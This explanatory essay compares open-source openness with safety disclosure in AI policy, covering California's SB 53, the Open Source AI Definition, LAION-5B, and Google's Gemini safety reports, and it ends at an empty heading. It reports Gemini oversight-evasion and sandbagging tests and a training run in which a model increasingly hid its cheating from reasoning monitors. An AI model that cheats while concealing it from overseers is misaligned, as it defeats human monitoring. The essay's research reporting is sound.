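# What transparency means to open-source advocates and to AI safety advocates

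## Two demands called transparency

In debates about artificial intelligence, transparency means letting people outside a company see into the AI systems it builds. Open-source advocates and AI safety advocates both campaign for it, but they ask for different things, and a developer can meet either demand without meeting the other. Open-source advocates want openness, which means that developers should release the model and the data and code behind it, so that others can inspect, run and change it. Safety advocates want safety disclosure, which means that developers should publish, or report to a government, how they assess and manage risk, what their tests found and what went wrong.

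The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) uses "transparency" in both senses. It is a staff analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, of SB 53, a bill on disclosure by frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). The bill became law later that month. In a passage on open-source AI, the staff write that access to a tool's code and parameters "increases transparency", though it also makes the tool easy to alter for "nefarious purposes". Nine pages later, they apply the phrase "a core transparency mechanism" to a document that large frontier developers must publish on how they manage catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't require anyone to release code or parameters, and a developer must describe, among other things, how it guards its unreleased parameters against unauthorised copying.

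### What outsiders can learn from each kind of material

The committee's "parameters" are mostly what the field calls weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if its developer released nothing else.

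Access to a model's weights helps outsiders test it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can use the weights to audit a model for bugs and biases, compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, and attack it with the same tools a real attacker would use. Some research into how models work internally also requires the weights, because an online service only returns answers.

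Weights do not show how the model came to be the way it is. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as "a glimpse into the final state of the model". An auditor who finds a bias in the outputs cannot trace its source from the weights alone. That requires the training data (the text, images and other material the model learned from) and the training code (the software that filtered the data and ran the training, with its settings). There is a separate dispute over how much of the data a developer must release before it may call a model open source.

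Data and code together would, in principle, let somebody else build a near copy, though few could afford to. The committee's staff note that universities lack the computing power to do research at the scale of the large developers. Even a complete list of what went into a model would not tell anyone what the finished model can do, so somebody has to test it. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, no practical theory yet predicts a leading model's abilities from the contents of its training data.

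Safety disclosure consists of documents about the developer's work. The most familiar is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, testing, risks and safeguards. Readers learn from it what the company looked for and what it says it found. The committee's staff complain that these cards vary widely in depth, and that this can make some models look inherently safer than others.

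A safety framework comes earlier and covers more than one model. In it, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. This gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but no evidence that the company meets it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank paper, that even where frameworks exist, there is "no way to verify either their implementation or effectiveness".

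Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a developer losing control of a model. They can show that a safeguard failed in practice, which a framework cannot. But they depend on the developer noticing the failure and describing it honestly.

Model weights and safety documentation have different gaps. Suppose a company writes in its system card that its model refused nearly every request for help with making a pathogen. If the weights are public, a sceptic can download the model and repeat the test. Otherwise, the sceptic can still query the company's online service, but that tests the model and the company's filters together, in whatever version the company is running that day.

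Other statements in a safety report can't be checked even with full access to a released model. These include who reviewed the test results, whether outside evaluators took part, and how the company uses models it has never released. The committee's staff were worried about the use of unreleased models, pointing out that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model reaches the public. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show it had kept certain material out of the training data without publishing the data. Casper and colleagues judge that these proofs require too much computation to be practical for the largest models.

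Developers who release their models' weights have mostly not been forthcoming about safety. Among organisations that released general-purpose models in 2025, Casper and colleagues selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They checked the documentation of each one's most popular model for five kinds of safeguard that matter for open weights. Six of the ten developers wrote at least a sentence or two about filtering training data for safety. One, OpenAI, had tested what happens when somebody tampers with its model. None wrote anything about the other three safeguards, which are training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages and tracing its copies. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken steps they did not report, but outsiders have no other record to go on. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released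 its most advanced models with open weights in 2025 and published no assessment of them against its own safety framework.

### Three questions for every case

Because "transparency" can mean any of these things, it helps to ask what a law, release or report makes visible, who can see it, and whether anyone can withdraw that access later.

Transparency can reveal the model, the company's conduct, or some of both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested around the time he vetoed an earlier safety bill, names four areas where the public knows too little: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. Open-source advocates would recognise the first as one of their concerns, and safety advocates would recognise the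 second and third.

Disclosure may be to everyone, a few selected testers or a government. Open weights go to everyone by definition, but safety disclosure often does not. Under SB 53, for instance, developers publish documents but may remove trade secrets and security details, and incident reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential. Bommasani and colleagues give one reason for a narrow audience. They recommend care with the details of a specific vulnerability, so that the people able to fix it hear first. Business groups that wanted SB 53 amended quoted this passage to the committee.

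Developers can also share weights with a few people before releasing them to everyone. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened an online service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI co-wrote that account, so it is partly a company's favourable description of its own conduct. Still, it shows that developers have choices besides fully open and fully closed.

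Model weights are hard to take back once released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but could do nothing about the copies already on other people's machines.

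Safety advocates consider this permanence the main danger of open weights, but for open-source advocates it is much of the attraction, because a user with a downloaded copy does not depend on the developer's continued goodwill. The first freedom listed in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is the freedom to use a system "without having to ask for permission".

Safety disclosure raises the opposite worry. A company can quietly stop publishing new reports, even though it cannot make readers forget the old ones. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported SB 53, told the committee that without a law, companies under competitive pressure might cut back the safety and disclosure programmes they had adopted voluntarily.

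### Who wants what, and why

Several organisations on the open-source side recur in the cases. The Open Source Initiative wants AI to offer the same benefits as open-source software, and it lists transparency as one of them, along with autonomy, easy reuse and collaborative improvement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects that closed models give users and developers little insight into AI systems or control over them. EleutherAI is a research group that trains and releases open language models, largely so that others can study them.

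Hugging Face, which calls its position "responsible openness", runs the platform where most of this sharing happens. Openness is a business as well as a cause, and Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that the platform holds more than three million models and promised to keep it open to every model builder.

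People from all four organisations signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories want openness for three purposes: independent research into the capabilities and harms of AI, public scrutiny of large systems, and lower barriers for newcomers. Safety disclosure might serve the first two but not the third, because nobody can build a product on a competitor's system card. The signatories concede that people can abuse open models, but reply that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer.

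On the safety side, Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, and Secure AI Project, a policy organisation, sponsored SB 53 together with Economic Security California Action. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI and grades companies on their safety practices, supported it. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or any of the four open-source organisations.

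The sponsors wanted disclosure to be a legal duty. The case for this duty rests on a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The committee's staff took the comparison from Bommasani and colleagues. Frontier developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and officials and outside experts should learn what they know in time to act on it. Disclosure also helps graders and testers such as the Future of Life Institute and METR, who can compare a company's promises with its reports, and its test results with their own.

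Open-source advocates and AI safety advocates overlap. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, signed the joint statement on openness and also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues. Longpre's co-authors on that paper include people from Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety and the British government's AI Security Institute, and together they ask for openness about "research, methods, and evaluations – not just weights". Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, jointly produced the framework by Tse and colleagues. Mozilla's *Sign the Petition* demands both open-source collaboration and enforceable rules that put safety first, and explicitly rejects self-regulation. In August 2026 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called on AI companies to disclose security breaches voluntarily, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO德朗格：AI企业应主动披露安全入侵事件* (2026), a Chinese news report.

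Some on the safety side have partly moved toward open-source advocates. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Amodei also wants every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, to undergo government testing before release. If a model did badly in testing, its weights might never be released, and people who make both demands would have to decide which matters more to them.

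## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over training data

Open-source advocates mostly agree that releasing weights alone is not enough, but they disagree about how much of its training data a developer must release. The dispute peaked in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition.

### How version 1.0 came about

The meaning of "open source" was settled long ago for ordinary software. A program is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it, and if its author supplies the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The Initiative's older definition requires this code in the "preferred form" for making changes. In 2022 the Initiative began asking what the preferred form of an AI system would be, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand.

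The Open Source Initiative carried these four freedoms over to AI almost unchanged. Deciding which components people need to exercise them was harder. In February 2024 volunteers in four working groups, each looking at a different system, voted on a list of components. The organisation explains in *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source?* that it counted a component as required if it received more than twice the average number of votes, and as not required if it received less than half the average.

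The volunteers judged weights and training code to be required, training datasets "maybe required", and model cards "likely not required". Safety advocates, by contrast, treat model cards as a bare minimum.

The Open Source Initiative says it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that did not require the training data could still exclude models that were plainly not open source, such as Meta's Llama 2. Volunteers tried the draft on 13 systems. Five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research group LLM360. Three more would have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. Most of the volunteers never finished their reviews because they could not find the documentation they needed.

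The board had set a deadline of October 2024. Partners had warned that companies were already misusing the term, and that European regulators might write their own definition if the work took too long. The board also required that some existing systems meet the definition.

Version 1.0 of the definition requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list where others can get any data that is publicly available or for sale.

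The Open Source Initiative says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that training data anyone may legally copy and pass on "must be shared". The definition itself explicitly requires developers to provide only descriptions and lists of the data.

### Can a description replace the data?

The Initiative's main argument for data information is legal. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that European copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Patients may agree to let a hospital use their records to develop a medical model without agreeing to have those records published. Copyright also varies between countries, and the report gives the example of Italy's state copyright on the statue of David. Any very large dataset will contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the Initiative doesn't think a model should lose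 its open-source status when such material is found.

Pythia's training data, for example, was the subject of a legal challenge in the United States, and the Initiative wanted a definition that Pythia could meet. The Initiative argues that if open-source developers could train only on data they were free to republish, they would be stuck in a tiny niche while their proprietary competitors trained on everything else.

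The second argument is that training data isn't really source code. People who want to change a finished model usually fine-tune its weights rather than retrain it from the original data. Even the original developer may not get the same model by repeating the training run. A good description of the data can also be useful without the data itself. The Open Source Initiative imagines a hospital that reads how another institution built its dataset, then assembles one with the same structure from its own patients' records.

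Bruce Schneier, a security expert, rejected this within days. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), he wrote that the training data is the source code, because "it's how the model gets programmed", and that models released without it should be called "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that the definition does not allow secret data, since developers must release everything they can legally share. He added that Meta and similar companies were fighting the definition because they wanted to decide for themselves what counted as open source.

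Bradley Kühn (2024) objected, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a model without its training data. Kühn works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' rights over software. Kühn thought the Open Source Initiative was wrong to refuse to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, because this gave too much influence to those selling AI systems. Kühn did not claim to know what the definition should require, but predicted that working it out would take at least a decade and proposed that the Initiative demote its definition to a set of recommendations in the meantime.

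The weights and code are usually enough to change how a model behaves, but a description of the training data is of limited help in finding out why it behaves as it does. A researcher might learn from the description that the developer used a certain web crawl and removed duplicates, but can't search it for a particular document. Data information is also the developer's own account, like a system card, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust.

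Some members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, wanted a stricter rule. Mo Zhou, who had been in the Llama 2 working group, proposed in April 2025 that Debian treat a model as non-free if its developer had not released the original training data and programs. According to Debian's *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), this would have kept such models out of the main section of the project's software archive. Eight other members seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it.

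### The definition since 2024

The argument continued inside the Initiative. Kühn had promised to run for its board to get the definition repealed. According to FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026), some members called the 2025 board election unfair after the organisation disqualified several candidates who opposed the definition. Maffulli left that October, and Duane O'Brien took over in April 2026.

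Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, still thought a year later that this definition was sufficient for AI. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, preferred to define openness separately for data, software and weights. She told FOSS Force (2025) that OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding text, the *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which sorts models into four tiers. "Weights available" models come with restrictions on use. "Open weights" models have an open-source licence. "Open source AI" adds the training code and the training data, although a developer may substitute data information where sharing is "legally or technically impossible". The top tier, "open source AI with open data", requires the training data without exception.

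The Initiative spent three months helping to draft this text, and it acknowledges that the G7's third tier is stricter than the Initiative's own definition. *Open Source Initiative Helps G7 Deliver Vision On AI Openness* (2026) explains that the ministers accept data information only where the data itself cannot be released. The G7 also calls openness a spectrum, whereas Maffulli insisted in 2025 that a system either is open source or isn't.

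Version 1.0 is still in force. In October 2026 the Initiative scheduled small meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona, called *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), to discuss the definition's future with people from industry, government and universities.

### Openwashing and how researchers grade releases

Critics accuse a company of openwashing when it describes a model as open but restricts users through the licence or withholds important parts. Meta is the usual example. It has long called its Llama models open source, but it does not release their training data, and the Llama 2 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

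The "open source" label attracts developers and in some places brings lighter legal duties, but it is hard to police. Kühn points out that the Initiative never secured a trademark on "open source", so it cannot stop anyone from using the words. It also does not certify individual models, partly because its volunteers had so much trouble finding the documentation in 2024. Perens told FOSS Force that the definition was supposed to reduce openwashing, but that openwashing was still the main problem a year later.

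For *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon read 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 in six American, French and Chinese newspapers. They found that journalists often used open-source terms inaccurately and presented models as either open or closed.

Several researchers have tried to avoid a single "open source" label by grading each component of a release separately. The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation publishes, divides a release into 17 components, including the data, several kinds of code, the weights and the documentation. The Initiative took its list of components from an early version of the framework. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University marked more than 40 generative models as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including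 the training data, the licence and the scientific papers about the model. They concluded that many models advertised as open source were open-weight at best.

A grade like this is much more informative than the word "open". But it measures what a developer has released, and a model can score very well even if no one has tested whether it is dangerous.

### Olmo 3 and Qwen3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases nearly everything used to build its Olmo models. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, and its largest version has 32 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, includes a model of the same size under an equally permissive licence, but Alibaba published only the weights, the code for running the model and a technical report. The report gives the size of the training data as about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects, and describes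 its sources in general terms.

| Material | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Safety questions it helps an outsider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | What will the model do once somebody has trained away its refusals? |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Yes | No | When did an ability or a bias first appear? |
| Training code and settings | Yes | No | Did the developer's filters work as described? |
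| Main training data | Yes | No | Did the model learn from private, illegal or hazardous material? Had it already seen the questions in a safety test? |
| Data for the final stages of training | Yes | No | Which examples taught the model to refuse? |

The last question about the main training data matters because a model that has memorised a test will look better than it is. Researchers can search Olmo's training data for the test questions, but with Qwen they have to look for indirect signs. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each problem in a popular mathematics test. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word, but none from a test published after its release. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in the training data, but only Alibaba can check. The same doubt could apply to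 a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Researchers can also run experiments on Olmo that would be impossible with weights alone. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data, continued the training, and watched the model memorise and then forget them. They needed both the original data and the checkpoints. The Open Source Initiative also mentions more practical uses of the data for downstream developers, who build on a model that someone else trained. They can check the data for copyright problems, bias, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material to corrupt the model.

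Few people can make full use of this. Olmo 3's main training run used nearly six trillion tokens, and Paris and colleagues note that auditing a large model may be beyond the means of any independent auditor, however open the model is. Olmo 3 is also much smaller than the leading models, so findings about how it learns may not apply to them. An outsider also could not learn from the files how the institute decided that the model was safe to release.

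### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

The best example of open data serving safety comes from image generators. In March 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. It was far larger than any other public dataset of its kind, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is illegal in most circumstances, so Thiel could not download all the images to check them. He started with entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for similar entries that PhotoDNA might have missed,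 and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, as the findings became public. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links using lists of known links and image fingerprints from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The removed links included the 1,008 from Thiel's report. LAION also gave people who held copies of the old dataset a way to find and delete the same entries.

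Thiel could not have done this with Stable Diffusion's weights alone, or with a company's private dataset. Datasets that no outsider has seen may contain similar material.

But the list had been public for 21 months by then, and anyone who downloaded it had working links to some of the abuse images. LAION could not recall those copies, or the models people had already trained. It could have avoided most of the harm from the release itself by checking its links against the child-protection lists before publishing, as it did the second time.

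### When the data itself is hazardous

Safety advocates have a similar worry about text that could help someone make a weapon. Some developers now remove such text before training, hoping the model will never learn it. If a developer skips this step and publishes its full dataset along with the model, everyone gets access to the hazardous documents too.

The best evidence that filtering works comes from people who favour openness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to classify the flagged ones. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as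 the others on general tests, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

More importantly for open weights, the effect of the filtering lasted. The team tried to undo it by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and found them far more resistant than models with safeguards added after training. EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute took part in the work.

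However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. Anyone who has the filtered-out documents can therefore get round the filter without any training, which is a reason not to publish them as a convenient collection.

A developer that filters its training data can still release exactly what it trained on. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did so in 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, then released the weights, the code and the filtered dataset. This should satisfy the Open Source AI Definition's data requirement, which covers only the data that a developer used.

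But the removed genomes were still available elsewhere. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It also became better than chance, though only slightly, at identifying mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system.

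The definition's code requirement could also enable misuse, because it covers the complete code for filtering the data. Someone could run a filter for weapons-related text over the same public web pages and keep what the developer discarded. The documents would already be on the web, but the filter would find them. Version 1.0 makes no exception for such filters, and the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* describe the responsible development of AI as "a separate conversation".

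## Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report and what safety advocates ask companies to publish

Safety advocates care more about what a developer found out about its model before release than about what went into the model. One of their clearest complaints is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, in March 2025 without a model card.

### Three weeks without a model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, according to the security company Promptfoo's review, *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The launch announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to *Google breaks its promises*, published soon afterwards in the newsletter Transformer.

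On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, added that the spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

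Google defended the delay by saying that the release was "experimental" and that the model card would come later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). But the public could already use the model through Google's website for developers, and Google soon offered it widely to American college students.

Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. The seven-page card listed benchmark scores, described the training data in general terms, and gave results from automated tests of whether the model broke Google's content rules. According to Google, the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too often and sounded "preachy". One bullet point mentioned the evaluations in Google's safety framework, which cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Google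 gave no results from them and named no outside testers.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes two explanations he considered: Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have finished testing and held back the results until the full release. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

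By 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had grown to 17 pages and included the missing results. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels as an early warning. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level but had crossed one alert threshold, for helping with cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 28 new hacking challenges at the level of a graduate student and four of 12 at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought that within months a new version might cut the cost of major cyberattacks to a tenth or less. The public had been using the model for at least three weeks before Google disclosed this.

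Google also said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made the company confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It gave no dates for the tests of 2.5, so Bankston's question remained unanswered.

A longer report followed in late June. On 29 August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter to Google's AI division. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and the British institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

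### What Google had promised

The parliamentarians based their accusation on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), which Google and 15 other companies accepted in May 2024. The companies promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, to assess each frontier model before deploying it, and not to deploy it if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

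Two of the commitments deal directly with transparency. Companies must tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted outsiders, including their home government. Companies must also explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing their models. Meta and Mistral, which have released the weights of many models, signed the commitments, although the text mentions weights only as something to protect from theft.

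Google published its framework on time, in May 2024, but many others did not. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with a published framework that December, when 20 had signed the commitments.

Whether the late model card broke the Seoul commitments is less clear. They set no deadline for reporting on an individual model and do not define deployment, so a company can call a public launch an experiment and delay its report. Critics had a stronger case under the promises Google made at the White House in July 2023. According to Nolan and Kahn, these covered every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and Google agreed to report on dangerous capabilities as far as it responsibly could. The first model card included no information on dangerous capabilities.

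To close these gaps, the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for every release. They also asked for the names of all government and independent testers and the dates of their tests.

### What safety advocates want published

Safety advocates want companies to publish the framework first, because a company that sets its limits after seeing a model's test results can set them just high enough for the model to stay under them. Companies do revise their frameworks, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain any changes publicly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it assesses before release, and outside experts could argue about the decision because the framework was public. Nobody could work out from a model's weights what its developer would have considered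 too dangerous to release.

Safety advocates also ask companies to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, with enough detail for an expert to judge them. In its May model card, Google described tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade supervision. In one, the model handled customer-support tickets and could get through more of them by cheating if an overseer didn't catch it. The model passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation well enough to change it.

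Open weights are most useful for this second item. But outsiders can start testing only after the weights are released, and their results do not show what the developer knew when it released them.

Advocates also want to know who else tested the model and under what conditions. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists the names of outside evaluators, their resources and the number of weeks they have among the information to share. Evaluators will probably find less with two days and a chat window than with two months and a version of the model without its safeguards. Google mentioned in its May card that outsiders had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but reported only its own results. This left a gap on chemical weapons, because Google's own experts did not assess the model's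 answers to open-ended questions about chemistry.

The fourth item is the reasoning behind the decision to release. Google wrote that an internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the evidence and made the decision, but it didn't explain what the council weighed or whether anyone disagreed, so readers have only the company's conclusion. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards, proposes that outside readers should be able to trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

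Finally, advocates ask companies to publish how they use models internally before release. A company's staff may spend months using a new model to write code or do AI research, and in that time it could do damage or speed up the development of its successor. In its 2025 model card, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro probably could not greatly accelerate AI research, but it based this on a benchmark and did not describe how its own staff used the model. Releasing the weights could not fill this gap, because the period of internal use before release is over by the time anyone can download them.

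California's SB 53 later made versions of most of these items legally required. Before then, open weights alone had not satisfied safety advocates. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 that same spring with a model card about as brief as Google's, and Kahn and Nolan report that safety researchers criticised it too. A developer can release weights and also report on risks, as OpenAI did when it published a risk report with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

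### Gemini 4 Argon

Google has since become much more forthcoming. Google DeepMind's list *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. The company also published a separate report on severe risks, *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, in which it admitted that its estimates of possible harm were "highly uncertain".

Gemini 4 Argon followed in autumn 2026. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was offering the model first to people who defend computer systems against attack. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that everyone could use it, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to its safety. This would meet the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, although the first outside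 users had access up to two weeks before the safety report came out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Google also assessed how far AI was automating AI research. It found that some parts were becoming automated, with humans still involved, but that the whole process had not accelerated significantly.

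Some of the results are unflattering. Models like Argon write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. Google analysed an existing small training run that had shaped this text directly, to estimate the effects of doing so. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent over the run. In a comparable run without this pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

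That run did not contribute to any model that Google sells, so nobody could have learned of it from Argon's weights. Google hasn't released those weights, the training data or the code, so outsiders can't rerun the training or recalculate the figures on hidden cheating.

### When companies report on themselves

Google wrote its own framework, chose and ran most of the tests, and decided what to publish. Even an honest company's results can depend heavily on its choice of test. In the April 2025 card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's rules on prompts with images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the May card, the improvement for the same model was 0.8 points. For text, the reported improvement grew from 3.6 points to 7. Google said it had improved its tests and warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures. But it described each test in a single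 line, so readers could not judge which version was better.

Companies also decide which models need a safety report. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o.

Selective reporting is hard to detect from outside. Google deserves some credit for publishing the results on hidden cheating, but they came from a small run that was not used in any of its products, and publishing them probably did the company little harm. Readers cannot know what else Google found. A company that tests little will also find few problems to report, so a reassuring report may only reflect limited testing.

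Even a complete report covers only the tests that exist when the company writes it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this at the time because the test for it did not exist. Open weights would help safety advocates here, because researchers could run new tests on an old model even after its developer has withdrawn it.

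The usual remedies are outside testers and penalties for false statements. Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent checks on companies' safety claims, along with legal protection for outside evaluators and for employees who report problems. But outside testers depend on the company for access to unreleased models, and a penalty for false statements does not apply to a company that omits its worst result, unless the law also specifies what it must report. Bankston called for "clear transparency requirements that the companies can't shirk" in April 2025, a week before Google published its first card.

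## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores both kinds of disclosure

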